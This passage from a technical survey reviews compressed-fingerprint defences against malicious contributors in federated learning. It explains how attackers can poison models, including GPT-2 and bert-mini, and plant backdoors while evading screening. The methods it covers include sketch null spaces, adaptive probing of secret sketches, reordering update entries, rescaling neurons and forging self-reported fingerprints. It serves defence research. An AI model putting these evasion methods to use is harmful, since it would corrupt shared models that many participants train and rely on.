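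Spectral Sentinel's reported average accuracy was 78.4% under 12 attacks with 40% of the contributors corrupted, compared with 63.4% for the best alternatives. In the largest test, 64 contributors, 35% of them malicious, fine-tuned GPT-2-Medium, a language model with 345 million parameters. With Spectral Sentinel, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.3, compared with 21.1 without an attack and at least 52.8 with other defences. The paper contains no experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size mentioned in its abstract.

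Mishra's central theorem does not hold as stated. The Marchenko-Pastur law requires independent entries with equal variance, but Mishra assumes only that each parameter's variance is bounded. Suppose each honest contributor draws one random number and adds it to every parameter of the shared mean. Each parameter's variance is then bounded, but all the variation lies along a single line, so the covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue and the rest are zero. Groups of contributors with different data would also produce large eigenvalues. Spectral Sentinel would flag this honest disagreement as an attack.

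Mishra also sketches a proof that detection becomes impossible when σ²f² reaches 0.25, where σ² is the variance of a parameter and f measures the number of attackers. This can't be a general boundary, because σ² depends on the units. Multiplying every update by ten multiplies σ² by 100 but doesn't change how easy the attack is to detect.

Spectral Sentinel does not test how short a fingerprint can be. Its sketch, Frequent Directions, summarises n updates as k vectors, each still with d entries. The tests used 32 to 64 contributors and k of 256 or 512, so the sketch had room for every update and compressed nothing. With more contributors than k, Frequent Directions' standard guarantee would allow an error in the variance of up to about the total variance divided by k, which is the same quantity that a random projection adds.

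Several other figures are hard to reconcile. According to Mishra, the full covariance matrix for the GPT-2 model takes 28 gigabytes, but with 345 million rows and columns it would take about 480 million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Four defences have an average accuracy of exactly 63.4% over the 12 attacks, and four others have exactly 58.4%, which is very unlikely if the experiments were separate. The results therefore need replication before they can count as evidence for spectral filtering at this scale.

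Even an ideal filter would be weak with only 64 contributors and 345 million parameters. If the noise is equal in all directions, attackers who make up 35% of the contributors could hide a shift of about 1,700σ.

### Lengths of encrypted updates

A projection is more reliable when the server needs only vector lengths. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025), two servers screen contributors' updates. Each contributor adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to the first server. The second server holds the mask but does not receive the masked update, so neither server can recover the update unless the two collude.

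One of the servers has a small trusted dataset and computes a reference gradient from it. The method gives a contributor more weight if its update points in a direction similar to the reference, and none if it points away. It also rescales every update to the reference's length, which limits the effect of very large updates. To do this, the servers need each update's length and its inner product with the reference.

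To compute the inner product, each server multiplies its own part by the reference, and one result is subtracted from the other. This works on the full vectors without encryption. The length is harder to compute because it involves products of the masked update and the mask, which different servers hold. The second server therefore encrypts the mask in a form that lets the first server calculate with it. Qin and colleagues measured about 2.9 milliseconds for the main encrypted operation, compared with 0.00005 milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication. One such operation for each of 11.2 million parameters would take about nine hours per contributor on a single processor core. Projecting the masked update and the mask first reduces this to 1,120 operations, which take about three seconds.

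By the scheme's formula, about 330 numbers are enough to keep a squared length within 20% of its true value with 99% probability. The fingerprints for its three models, which have 0.27 to 11.2 million parameters, contain between 1,120 and 3,200 numbers. Underestimating the squared length by 20% would give a contributor about 25% too much weight before the servers adjust for the other contributors. This error is tolerable, and it can't make an update that points away from the reference acceptable, because the projection does not affect the sign of the inner product.

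The experiments had 100 contributors, ten of whom took part in each round. In tests on two image datasets with up to 40% attackers, only this scheme and FLTrust, the unencrypted method it copies, kept accuracy stable under every attack. Accuracy also stayed stable as Qin and colleagues compressed the updates further, up to a factor of 10,000. Compression cut processing time by a factor of 25 to 35.

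This is good evidence that short projections preserve lengths, but it is little evidence about spectral filters, because the scheme never searches the fingerprints for a direction of large variance. It detects attackers mainly by comparing full-length updates with trusted data. Qin and colleagues also observe that larger models have smaller errors at the same compression ratio. This is because the same ratio gives a larger model a longer fingerprint, and the error depends on the fingerprint's length k, not on the ratio k/d.

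Unlike PDR, the scheme draws its matrix once, before training starts, and uses it in every round. The servers hide the matrix from the contributors, but the threat model allows one server to share its information with a curious contributor, who may also be malicious. An attacker who obtained the matrix could prepare a very large update with a short fingerprint, which the rescaling step would fail to shrink.

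## Harmful updates with a harmless sketch

An attacker who knows the sketching matrix can get a very large update past any linear sketch that is shorter than the update. The harm depends on when the attacker learns the matrix and whether anyone checks the full update afterwards.

### Changes that leave the sketch the same

Suppose each update has three numbers (x, y, z) and its fingerprint is the single number x − y + z. An honest update of (2, 1, 1) has the fingerprint 2. Adding (1, 1, 0) changes the fingerprint by 1 − 1 = 0, and adding (0, 1, 1) changes it by −1 + 1 = 0. Adding any multiples of these two changes also leaves it at 2. An attacker can therefore add 1000 times the first change and send (1002, 1001, 1), which has the same fingerprint as the honest update. The changes that don't affect the fingerprint form a plane, so they cover two of the three dimensions.

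A change to the update leaves a sketch of k numbers the same only if it satisfies k linear equations. The changes that do so make up the null space of the sketch. Each equation removes at most one of the update's d dimensions, so the null space has at least d − k dimensions. With a billion parameters and a sketch of 10,000 numbers, that is at least 999,990,000.

Not every change in the null space is harmful, but almost any harmful change can be put there with a small correction. Suppose a Count Sketch adds up a billion parameters in 10,000 buckets, an average of 100,000 per bucket. The attacker picks a damaging direction, works out how much it would alter each bucket, and cancels that amount by slightly adjusting all the parameters in the bucket. If the attacker picked the direction without regard to the sketch, the correction typically removes only one part in 100,000 of the direction's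 squared length. The attacker can then multiply the corrected change by any number without altering the sketch.

### Guarantees for updates chosen in advance

The guarantee that random projections preserve distances still holds, because it covers only updates fixed before the random draw. In the three-number example, suppose the defender draws the three signs at random. The squared fingerprint of the change (1, 1, 0) is then 4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to the correct value of 2. But once the defender has drawn +, −, +, the fingerprint of this change is 0, and an attacker who knows the signs can choose it.

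*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) describes this as the difference between a "for each" and a "for all" guarantee. A "for each" guarantee means that a random matrix is very likely to work for any one vector, while a "for all" guarantee means that a single matrix works for every vector. No sketch with k smaller than d can preserve the lengths of all vectors, because every vector in its null space has a sketch of zero.

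A sketch can also overstate a length. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a vector whose signs all match the random signs of the sketch. If the vector has 1,000 entries of size 1, its squared length is 1,000, but a one-number sketch estimates it as 1,000,000.

Cryptography offers little help when the matrix is public. Woodruff and Zhou report that a sketch can estimate lengths to within a factor of M√(d/k) if all entries are whole numbers between −M and M and the attacker has limited computing power. For a billion parameters and a fingerprint of 10,000 numbers, that factor is 316 even if every entry is −1, 0 or 1. This is too coarse for a filter that has to tell an honest distance from one twice as large.

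### Working out a secret sketch from its answers

Keeping the matrix secret protects the defender only for a while, because every decision based on the sketch reveals something about the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff consider an attacker who can submit any vector and learns only whether the defender judges it short or long.

The attacker begins with random vectors. Those the defender judges to be long tend to lie slightly more along the directions the sketch measures. The attacker learns almost nothing from a single vector, but can collect many and compute the direction they have most in common, which lies almost entirely within the measured directions. The attacker then repeats this with vectors at right angles to the directions already found. After at most k repetitions, the attacker knows nearly all the measured directions and can build long vectors that barely affect the sketch.

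The attack defeats every linear sketch unless k is almost as large as d. It works no matter how the defender interprets the sketch or how much computing power the defender has. The number of vectors it needs is polynomial in k, but the polynomial is large, so the theorem by itself is not much of a practical threat.

Later attacks need far fewer attempts. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the random-sign projection when it is used to estimate a vector's length. The attacker sees the estimate after every change. They start with one large entry and then raise other entries from 0 to 1, one at a time, which adds exactly 1 to the true squared length each time. If the estimate rises by less than 1, the attacker raises that entry again, to 2. The vector gradually fills with entries whose effect the sketch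 underestimates. After a number of steps proportional to k, the estimate is less than half the true squared length with 90% probability.

Count Sketch has a similar weakness. In practice it often consists of several independent tables of buckets, and the defender takes the median of their estimates. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed that when this standard method is used to find the largest entries of a vector, it fails after a number of queries proportional to the number of tables. In their simulations, about 500 queries against 100 tables created a bias as large as the sketch's ordinary noise. They also designed a variant with added noise that withstands a number of queries roughly proportional to the square of the number of tables.

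*Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method of reading a Count Sketch can do much better. Its attack needs queries in proportion to the square of the number of tables, and also works against length estimates from random-sign projections. Each query is a vector with one large entry and random noise elsewhere. The attacker notes whether the defender reports the large entry, adds up the noise vectors from the queries where it was reported and subtracts the others. The bias in this sum grows in proportion to the number of queries, while its length grows only with the square root. Only the final vector depends on earlier answers, so the preceding queries could pass for normal use.

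Over 10,000 rounds of training, thirty attackers can learn up to 300,000 times whether the defender accepted an update. That maximum is larger than 250,000, the square of the length of a sketch of 500 numbers. The theorems leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a defender should not reuse a secret sketch for a whole run.

The simple remedy is to draw a new matrix every time, which Cohen and colleagues describe as trivially sufficient. Hardt and Woodruff point out that some systems can't do this because they keep only the sketch and discard the original vector. Training doesn't have this problem, because contributors produce new updates in every round. A server that receives full updates can draw the matrix after they have all arrived, so no attacker can fit an update to it. A server can use Projected Dimensionality Reduction in this way.

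The difficulty returns when fingerprints are used to avoid sending full updates. Contributors then have to compute their own fingerprints, so they must know the matrix before they send their updates.

### Poisoning or wasted downloads

In the September 2026 revision of *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala and colleagues address this problem for networks without a server, where the full model takes the place of the update. Their system, SketchGuard, uses Count Sketches to decide which neighbours' models to download.

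SketchGuard can use any filter that accepts or rejects a neighbour's model by its distance from the participant's own. The main experiments use BALANCE, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024). With BALANCE, participant i accepts the model of neighbour j in round t of T if

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ γ × e^(−κt/T) × |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models and the bars stand for length. The right-hand side is the acceptance radius. The constant γ sets its size at the start, and κ determines how fast it shrinks.

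Rangwala and colleagues prove that screening with any publicly known linear sketch fails in one of two ways. The attacker takes an acceptable model w, chooses a unit vector v from the sketch's null space, and sends w + Mv, with M larger than the acceptance radius. This model has the same sketch as w, so it passes the screening. If the receiver relies on the sketch alone, the harmful model enters the average, and the damage grows without limit as M grows. If the receiver downloads the full model and measures the distance exactly, it rejects the model, but only after using the bandwidth to download it. The attacker can force this wasted download on every neighbour in every round.

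An earlier version of the paper reached a more favourable conclusion, that compression widens the acceptance radius by only a small factor because a sketch approximately preserves distances. That argument wrongly applied the guarantee to models that an attacker could have fitted to the sketch. The experiments in that version did not reveal the mistake because none of the four standard attacks they used exploited the sketch. SketchGuard's test error differed from BALANCE's by only 0.38 percentage points on average.

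The revision tests the failure directly. Fifty participants trained image classifiers with between 0.83 and 1.07 million parameters for 35 rounds, using fingerprints of 400 numbers. Each pair of participants had a 30% chance of being neighbours. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, 40% of the participants were attackers who knew the sketch in advance. When the other participants relied on sketches alone, their models misclassified 97.9% of the test images, the same rate as random guessing among the 47 classes.

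With 30% attackers, relying on sketches alone gave a test error of 0.935 on FEMNIST and 0.686 on CIFAR-10. Exact checks of the downloaded models reduced these to 0.492 and 0.483, about the same as with BALANCE on full models. But the participants then had to download every attacker's model, so the sketches didn't reduce the amount downloaded.

### Committing before the sketch exists

SketchGuard prevents both failures by changing the order of events. In each round:

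1. Every participant trains its model and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Sending a different model later would produce a different hash.
2. When the hashes are in, the participants obtain a random seed, which defines the Count Sketch for this round.
3. They compute the sketches of their models and send them to their neighbours.
4. Each participant downloads the full models of the neighbours whose sketches are close enough to its own.
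5. It checks each downloaded model against the published hash and the reported sketch, and bans the sender if either does not match.
6. It applies BALANCE's exact distance test and averages the models that pass with its own.

The seed can come from a public randomness service, or the participants can generate it together if at least one of them is honest. Attackers may still study every earlier round before choosing their models, but they can't fit a model to a sketch that doesn't exist yet. The distance-preservation guarantee therefore applies to their models as well.

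With this order, SketchGuard again moved less data than BALANCE in the EMNIST test with attackers who use the null space. It moved 11% less with 10% attackers and 41% less with 40% attackers, with the same test error as BALANCE. Rangwala and colleagues also fine-tuned bert-mini, a language model with 11.2 million parameters, with ten participants. With 40% attackers, a version that used a public seed and exact checks had the same test error as SketchGuard but moved 1.7 times as much data.

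The ban is necessary because participants report their own sketches. An attacker can commit to a harmful model, wait for the seed, and then send a neighbour a copy of that neighbour's own sketch. The distance between the sketches is zero, so the neighbour downloads the model. The exact test then rejects the model, but without a ban the attacker can repeat this every round.

On EMNIST with 30% attackers, 159 links connected honest participants to attackers. Without the ban, forged sketches caused 5,553 wasted downloads in 35 rounds, almost one per link per round. The ban reduced this to 159, exactly one per link, and no participant banned an honest neighbour. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums, so a network that mixes them would need to compare sketches with a small tolerance or use exact integer arithmetic.

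Committing before the random draw also works with a server. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RiseFL, a system that does this while keeping individual updates hidden from the server. Contributors first commit to their updates in encrypted form. The server then publishes a random number, from which everyone derives the same list of random vectors. Each contributor takes the dot product of its update with each vector and proves, without revealing the results, that the sum of the squared results is below a limit. This shows that the update is probably not too long.

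In RiseFL, the order protects the server from contributors, but contributors also need protection from the server. If the server could choose the vectors freely, it could use (1, 0, 0, …) every time and learn the approximate size of the first parameter. To prevent this, everyone derives the vectors from a hash of the server's number and the contributors' public keys.

The check is deliberately lenient, so that an honest contributor fails it with a probability of only about 2⁻¹²⁸. With 4,000 random vectors, an update about 15% longer than the limit has an even chance of passing. RiseFL very reliably catches much longer updates, but it limits only length, so a harmful update of normal length passes.

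### Models near the acceptance radius

A sketch drawn late is still approximate. With 400 numbers, the theoretical standard deviation of an estimated squared distance is about 7% of the true value, and Rangwala and colleagues measured 9.2%. If squared lengths can be off by 15% in either direction, screening can give the wrong answer for any model whose distance is between 0.86 and 1.16 times the acceptance radius. An attacker who doesn't know the sketch can still place a model just outside the radius and hope it is accepted by mistake.

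The table shows the test error on EMNIST when 30% of participants send models at a chosen distance from the receiver's own. "Sketch only" means SketchGuard without the exact test.

| Distance, as a multiple of the radius | BALANCE, full models | Sketch only | SketchGuard | Attackers' models that pass the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 73.7% |
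| 1.05 | 0.292 | 0.682 | 0.292 | 17.6% |
| 1.20 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0% |

At 1.05 times the radius, BALANCE rejects every false model. The sketch accepted about one in six, which raised the test error from 0.292 to 0.682. The exact test removed the effect. On FEMNIST, the error was 0.893 with the sketch only and 0.499 with SketchGuard. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the errors were 0.591 and 0.485.

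Rangwala and colleagues repeated the tests with a sample of 400 coordinates as the fingerprint. When the coordinates were public and never changed, attackers altered only the other parameters and raised the test error to 0.940. Drawing new coordinates after the commitment stopped this attack. But a sample of coordinates gives a noisier estimate of distance than Count Sketch, so 53.4% of the models just outside the radius passed. The test error was 0.858 without the exact test and 0.293 with it. A screening system therefore needs a late draw to stop attackers from avoiding the sampled coordinates, and an exact test to catch harmful models that pass because of the noise.

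Attackers can still waste some bandwidth, for example by adding a large number to one parameter and subtracting it from another. If both parameters fall into the same bucket with the same sign, the two changes cancel in the sketch. With 400 buckets the chance of this is 1 in 800, and 20 of 16,660 attempts succeeded. Even without the exact test this did little harm, because each success affected only one neighbour in one round.

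A more effective method is for the attacker to prepare several models, commit to a different set for each neighbour and send whichever one passes once the seed is known. With 64 candidates, 84.9% of attempts led to a download, compared with 17.4% for a single candidate. The exact test rejected all these models, so the test error stayed at about 0.29. Using the median of five Count Sketches instead of one reduced the wasted downloads, from 66.4% to 33.8% of attempts with 16 candidates.

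### How much screening saves

SketchGuard avoids only the downloads of models that the exact filter would have rejected. With 30% attackers whose models lie far outside the radius, it moved 70% as much data as a full exchange. Two of the six standard attacks tested produce models that BALANCE accepts, and under those attacks SketchGuard moved as much data as BALANCE. It also saved no data when nobody attacked, and each round on simulated slow connections took 21% longer because participants waited for one another's hashes and sketches. With 30% attackers, the rounds were 26% shorter than BALANCE's.

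Ordinary compression saves more data than screening. Sending each parameter with 8 bits instead of 32 cut the data to a quarter, with or without attackers, and adding screening cut it to 17% of a full exchange. Changing who sends the models can also save more time than screening. When most slow participants were neighbours of fast data-centre machines, letting those machines pass models on cut the round time by 81% without any screening, compared with 18% for screening alone.

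The benefit of screening should grow with the size of the model, but the evidence for this comes from measurements of data transfer and computation time, not from training. For a participant with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters, Rangwala and colleagues found that rejecting half the neighbours cuts the data received per round from 72 gigabytes to 36. At 50 megabits per second, the round then takes 95 minutes instead of 191. The participant's own computation rises from 25 to 89 seconds, which hardly matters at that connection speed.

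### Harm inside the acceptance radius

The most damaging results in the table come from models that BALANCE is designed to accept. At 0.80 times the radius, the test error was about 0.91 in every version, with or without compression. At 0.95 times the radius, SketchGuard did slightly better than BALANCE, but only because noise in the sketch made it reject about a quarter of the harmful models.

BALANCE's standard settings explain much of this. With γ = 2 and κ = 1, the acceptance radius shrinks during training from twice the length of the participant's own model to about 0.74 times that length. An all-zero model is useless, but its distance from the participant's model is exactly the length of the participant's model, so the participant would accept it from a neighbour for the first 69% of training.

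The radius is also widest when attacks do the most harm. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* reports a test of the coordinate-wise median with attackers active for all or part of the training. The highest test error was 0.55 when they attacked only during the first half, 0.38 when they attacked only during the second, and 0.63 when they attacked throughout.

A smaller radius reduces the damage. For models at 0.95 times the radius, Rangwala and colleagues found that BALANCE's test error fell from 0.90 with γ = 2 to 0.57 with γ = 1 and 0.34 with γ = 0.5. They still attribute the weakness to the filter itself and not to one setting. Any radius does leave room for some harm, but most of the damage in this test came from a very wide one. A defender can shrink the radius only so far, because honest models also differ from one another. In the original tests of BALANCE, a variant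 that wrongly rejected many honest models did worse.

Attackers can get past other filters in a similar way. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack whose updates stay within the usual range of values, lengths and angles while steering the model towards the attacker's goal. The attacker decides how much to disguise each update based on signs of whether the defence accepted earlier ones. The attack defeated all nine robust aggregation methods tested, including those based on single coordinates, distances and clusters. It does not rely on a sketch, so changing the random seed every round would not stop it.

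The convergence proofs for SketchGuard have the same limitation. Every model that enters the average has passed BALANCE's exact test, so the bounds on the training error do not depend on the length of the fingerprint. They do include a term for the attackers' models that pass the test, which depends on the acceptance radius and does not shrink as training continues. Late seeds and exact checks keep compression from adding a new weakness, but reducing the harm from accepted models requires a better filter.

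## Fingerprints made from statistics, hashes and model outputs

Every linear sketch has a null space, but a server can stop attackers from using it by drawing the sketch after they have committed to their updates. Many fingerprints are not linear, and may be lists of statistics, strings of bits, or records of how a model responds to test inputs. A useful way to judge any fingerprint is by its invariances, which are the changes to an update that leave the fingerprint the same. If some of those changes are harmful, screening by fingerprint can't detect them. Contributors who compute their own fingerprints can also lie about them.

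Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-determining features of almost any image without changing the classifier's internal activations.

Like a linear sketch, any fingerprint much shorter than the update will stay the same under some changes to the update. However, a non-linear fingerprint can limit the size of those changes. If it includes the update's length, for example, an attacker can rotate the update but can't lengthen it without changing the fingerprint.

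### TinyGuard's statistics

TinyGuard computes these features from each update:

- three measures of size: the length, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the largest absolute value
- the length of each layer's part of the update, divided by the total length
- the mean, variance and skewness of the entries, where skewness measures how lopsided their distribution is
- the share of entries that are almost zero
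- the share of the total absolute value that the few largest entries account for

The server takes the median of each feature over all contributors and measures how far each fingerprint lies from these medians. To score a contributor, it subtracts the median distance from that contributor's distance and divides by the typical deviation from the median distance. The server leaves out contributors whose score exceeds a threshold and averages the full-length updates from the rest.

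Mahdavi and colleagues call their threshold adaptive, but it always equals λ, a parameter they usually set between 2 and 3. They define the threshold as the median score plus λ times the typical deviation of the scores, and after the rescaling the median is always 0 and the typical deviation is always 1.

The formulas also combine the features without putting them on a common scale. In an update with a million entries of size 0.001, the absolute values add up to 1,000, while the length is 1 and none of the shares can exceed 1. A 1% difference in this sum between two honest updates is 10, which outweighs almost everything else, so TinyGuard as written mostly compares this one sum.

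### Reordering the entries

Rearranging the values within a layer doesn't change any of the features. The table shows this for a layer with four parameters. "Largest share" is the largest entry's share of the total absolute value.

| Feature | (4, 1, 0, −1) | Reordered: (−1, 0, 1, 4) | Signs reversed: (−4, −1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 6 | 6 |
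| Largest absolute value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Variance | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Skewness | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Share of zeros | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Largest share | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The reordered update has the same fingerprint as the original, although the angle between them is about 116 degrees. Reversing all the signs turns the update by 180 degrees and changes only the mean and the skewness. If the entries are symmetric around zero, those two do not change either. For example, (−3, −1, 1, 3) is both a reordering and the negative of (3, 1, −1, −3).

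An attacker can use this without seeing anyone else's update. They compute an honest gradient from their own data and choose a harmful direction. They then reorder the gradient's entries within each layer, so that its largest entry sits where the harmful direction's largest entry is, its second largest where the second largest is, and so on, and the result still has the fingerprint of an honest update.

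The reordered update's alignment with the harmful direction depends on how the entries are distributed. Mahdavi and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a large layer where both sets of entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, the alignment is close to 1. If the harmful direction instead raises or lowers each parameter by the same amount, the alignment is about 0.8. It is lower if the harmful direction is concentrated in a few parameters, or in layers that honest updates barely change.

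This contradicts the paper's claim that it is "mathematically impossible" for an attack to be both stealthy and effective. The evidence for that claim comes from a single optimisation method, which changed the update in small steps to balance matching an honest fingerprint against following a harmful direction. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave more weight to matching the fingerprint, the update's alignment with the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. That shows only that this search did not find a good attack. A method that adjusts entries gradually may well miss a rearrangement of them.

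TinyGuard limits the size of false updates. But if a fifth of the contributors are attackers who send updates as long as the honest ones, they can still move the average by up to two fifths of that length. With independent noise, this error again grows with √d.

### What the TinyGuard tests show

Most of the tests had 50 contributors. A fifth of them were Byzantine and sent random noise, sent reversed or enlarged gradients, or trained on false labels. On MNIST, a small network had an average accuracy of 96.7% with TinyGuard, 95.9% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum. On Fashion-MNIST, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, of which about 220,000 were trained, reached 69.9% with TinyGuard and 70.4% with the trimmed mean.

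The accuracy tables don't include a plain average, so they don't show how much harm the attacks would have done without a defence. Some attacks may have done little. For example, if all contributors share a gradient g and a fifth of them reverse it, the plain average is 0.8g − 0.2g = 0.6g, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

Mahdavi and colleagues also report a "detection precision" of about 0.80 in further tests with reversed gradients, but the paper doesn't define the term. Precision normally means the share of removed contributors who are attackers, and by that definition 0.80 is a fairly good result. The figure could also be the share of remaining contributors who are honest. In these tests 80% of all contributors were honest, so that share would be about 0.80 even if the filter removed nobody or removed contributors at random.

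The figure also hardly changed with the threshold, at 0.800 for both λ = 2.5 and λ = 10. If honest contributors' sums of absolute values follow a bell curve, the lower threshold removes about 9% of those contributors in each round and the higher one almost none. True precision should therefore rise clearly with λ, unless the filter removes attackers at the same rate as honest contributors, as the formulas predict when attackers only reverse their signs. The reported numbers aren't enough to show whether this happened, and it is unclear which model produced them. According to the text, these tests used MNIST, but the baseline accuracy of 67.8% matches the transformer's result on Fashion-MNIST.

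### Reading only the normalisation layers

A fingerprint can also be a small part of the update itself. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the changes to a language model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between its other layers. The server compares these changes with the latest changes from every contributor seen so far, then averages the full updates from contributors whose changes look typical.

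FedLNS was tested on three small language models trained from scratch by 200 contributors. The attackers among them trained on randomly chosen words in place of the correct ones. When the share of attackers rose from 0 to 40%, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 3% with FedLNS and by 28% with a plain average. But even without an attack, the perplexity was about 1,250, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were guessing among 1,250 equally likely words.

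FedLNS checks only the normalisation layers, so an attacker can train honestly, keep the resulting changes to those layers and alter every other parameter. Li and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. The attackers they tested followed the normal training procedure on bad data, which changed their normalisation layers in unusual ways.

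### Comparing what models compute

Two models with different parameters can behave in the same way, and a small change to the parameters can make a model behave very differently. Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, therefore compare the outputs of contributors' models. Their system, LiBRA, works on classifiers, which give each input one raw score, or logit, per class. In each round, every contributor does the following:

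1. Train the model on its own data.
2. Generate ten random input patterns for each class. Everyone starts from the same patterns.
3. Adjust each pattern over 1,000 steps so that the trained model gives the pattern's class as high a score as possible.
4. Record the scores of all classes for each pattern, and average them over the ten patterns for each class.

With ten classes, the result is a table of 10 × 10 numbers, which takes 400 bytes however large the model is. The contributor sends it with the update. The server then runs Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several selected updates) or Bulyan as usual, but computes the distances between these tables instead of the updates. LiBRA calls the three versions Krum-Lite, Multi-Krum-Lite and Bulyan-Lite.

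In the tests, two of the ten or twelve contributors in each round were attackers. They either used false labels or planted a backdoor, which makes the model choose the attacker's class when an image contains a certain pattern of pixels. The table shows the results for a one-pixel backdoor in a network with about 550,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so chance alone would produce a success rate near 10%.

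| Rule | Accuracy on normal images (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 98.4 |
| Krum | 71.4 | 10.6 |
| Krum-Lite | 76.9 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.4 | 10.4 |
| Multi-Krum-Lite | 81.1 | 10.3 |
| Bulyan | 71.9 | 52.8 |
| Bulyan-Lite | 74.9 | 10.2 |

Across 11 combinations of attack, dataset and network in which the attack worked against a plain average, all three versions of LiBRA kept the attack's success rate below 20%. Every backdoor succeeded at least 86% of the time against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

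Tijani and colleagues also used several fingerprints to rank the same updates by how suspicious they looked. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attacker ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest contributor. It was at least 0.988 for LiBRA and at least 0.993 for the full updates, but fell as low as 0.70 for a random projection. That projection had only ten numbers, while LiBRA's table has 100, so the comparison doesn't show that outputs make better fingerprints than projections of the same size.

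The paper proves that the selection step excludes every attacker if the attackers' fingerprints are far enough from the honest ones. For the proof to apply to Krum-Lite with ten contributors and two attackers, each attacker's fingerprint must be at least about 10% further from every honest fingerprint than any two honest fingerprints are from each other. A gap that large is plausible for attackers who ignore the defence, but an adaptive attacker would try to make it smaller.

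### Equal outputs from unequal parameters

Tijani and colleagues point out that their largest network, with 4.9 million parameters, can be changed slightly in more than four million independent directions without changing the fingerprint. An attacker could search among these for a backdoor that the patterns don't reveal. The starting patterns are also the same in every round, so the attacker can compute the fingerprint during training and penalise any deviation from an honest one.

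A simpler attack changes the parameters without changing the model's behaviour. In many networks, a neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. Suppose the weights into and out of such a neuron are both 1. If an attacker changes them to 100 and 0.01, the two changes cancel out, so the output for every input stays the same, and so does the fingerprint.

But the server averages parameters. If Multi-Krum-Lite selects this attacker and two honest contributors, the average weight into the neuron is (1 + 1 + 100) / 3 = 34, and the average weight out of it is (1 + 1 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.67. The neuron's contribution is therefore 34 × 0.67, or about 23 times too strong. The attacker can rescale many neurons this way, each by a different factor.

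This would not immediately harm Krum-Lite, because it adopts one contributor's whole model, which still works correctly. Bulyan-Lite would probably discard the extreme weights, because it also filters each parameter separately. The weakness arises when the server evaluates models by their outputs but combines their parameters. Tijani and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, so none of their tests covers this weakness.

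### Misreported fingerprints

A LiBRA attacker doesn't need to find an invariance, however, because contributors report their own fingerprints. The attacker can train an honest model, compute its fingerprint and send that fingerprint with a poisoned update. The server doesn't compare the fingerprint with the update. Tijani and colleagues mention forged fingerprints among the attacks they have not examined.

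The server receives the full parameters for averaging, so it could recompute the fingerprints. On the largest network this takes about 19 seconds per contributor, or just over three minutes for ten, while Krum compares the full updates in 0.24 seconds on the same graphics card. Checking only the three contributors whom Multi-Krum-Lite selects would still take almost a minute. Recomputing fingerprints would also defeat one purpose of the method, selecting contributors without reading their parameters. The server can't recompute them at all if encryption hides individual updates from it.

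Contributors could instead prove that their fingerprints are correct, and such proofs exist for simple quantities. In *VeilFL* (2026), contributors prove that a hidden update is not too long, as in RiseFL, but they split the update between two servers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses similar proofs to check the server. Without revealing the updates to the public, the server must show that it correctly calculated the similarity scores, excluded low-scoring updates and averaged the rest. In an extension, contributors also prove that the updates and lengths they submit match what they committed to.

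Lesaignoux and colleagues designed their filter around sums, products and simple comparisons because more complicated operations require more computation to prove. Even so, the proofs take minutes at the scale they tested. A proof for LiBRA would have to cover 1,000 steps of optimisation through a whole neural network, which is a much larger calculation.

### LSHFed's strings of bits

Locality-sensitive hashing turns vectors into short codes so that similar vectors usually get similar codes. *LSHFed* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each column of a model's weight matrices. The system takes the dot product of the column with one or more fixed vectors, and records 1 for each result that is zero or more and 0 for each that is negative.

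Each fixed vector defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of the plane the column is on. If the planes are random, the chance that two columns get different bits is proportional to the angle between them. It is 10% for columns 18 degrees apart, 50% for columns at right angles and 100% for opposite ones. The number of differing bits therefore measures the angle between two columns.

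LSHFed assigns contributors to groups. An aggregator adds up each group's updates, computes the hash bits of the sum and sends them to a trusted verifier. The verifier compares them with the hash bits of the update it chose in the previous round. In the experiments, it adopts the sum of the closest group and discards the others. Contributors add random masks to their updates that cancel out in the sum, so the aggregator doesn't see individual updates. The hash bits can be as little as 0.07% of the size of the full update, but the system still has to transmit the full updates for averaging.

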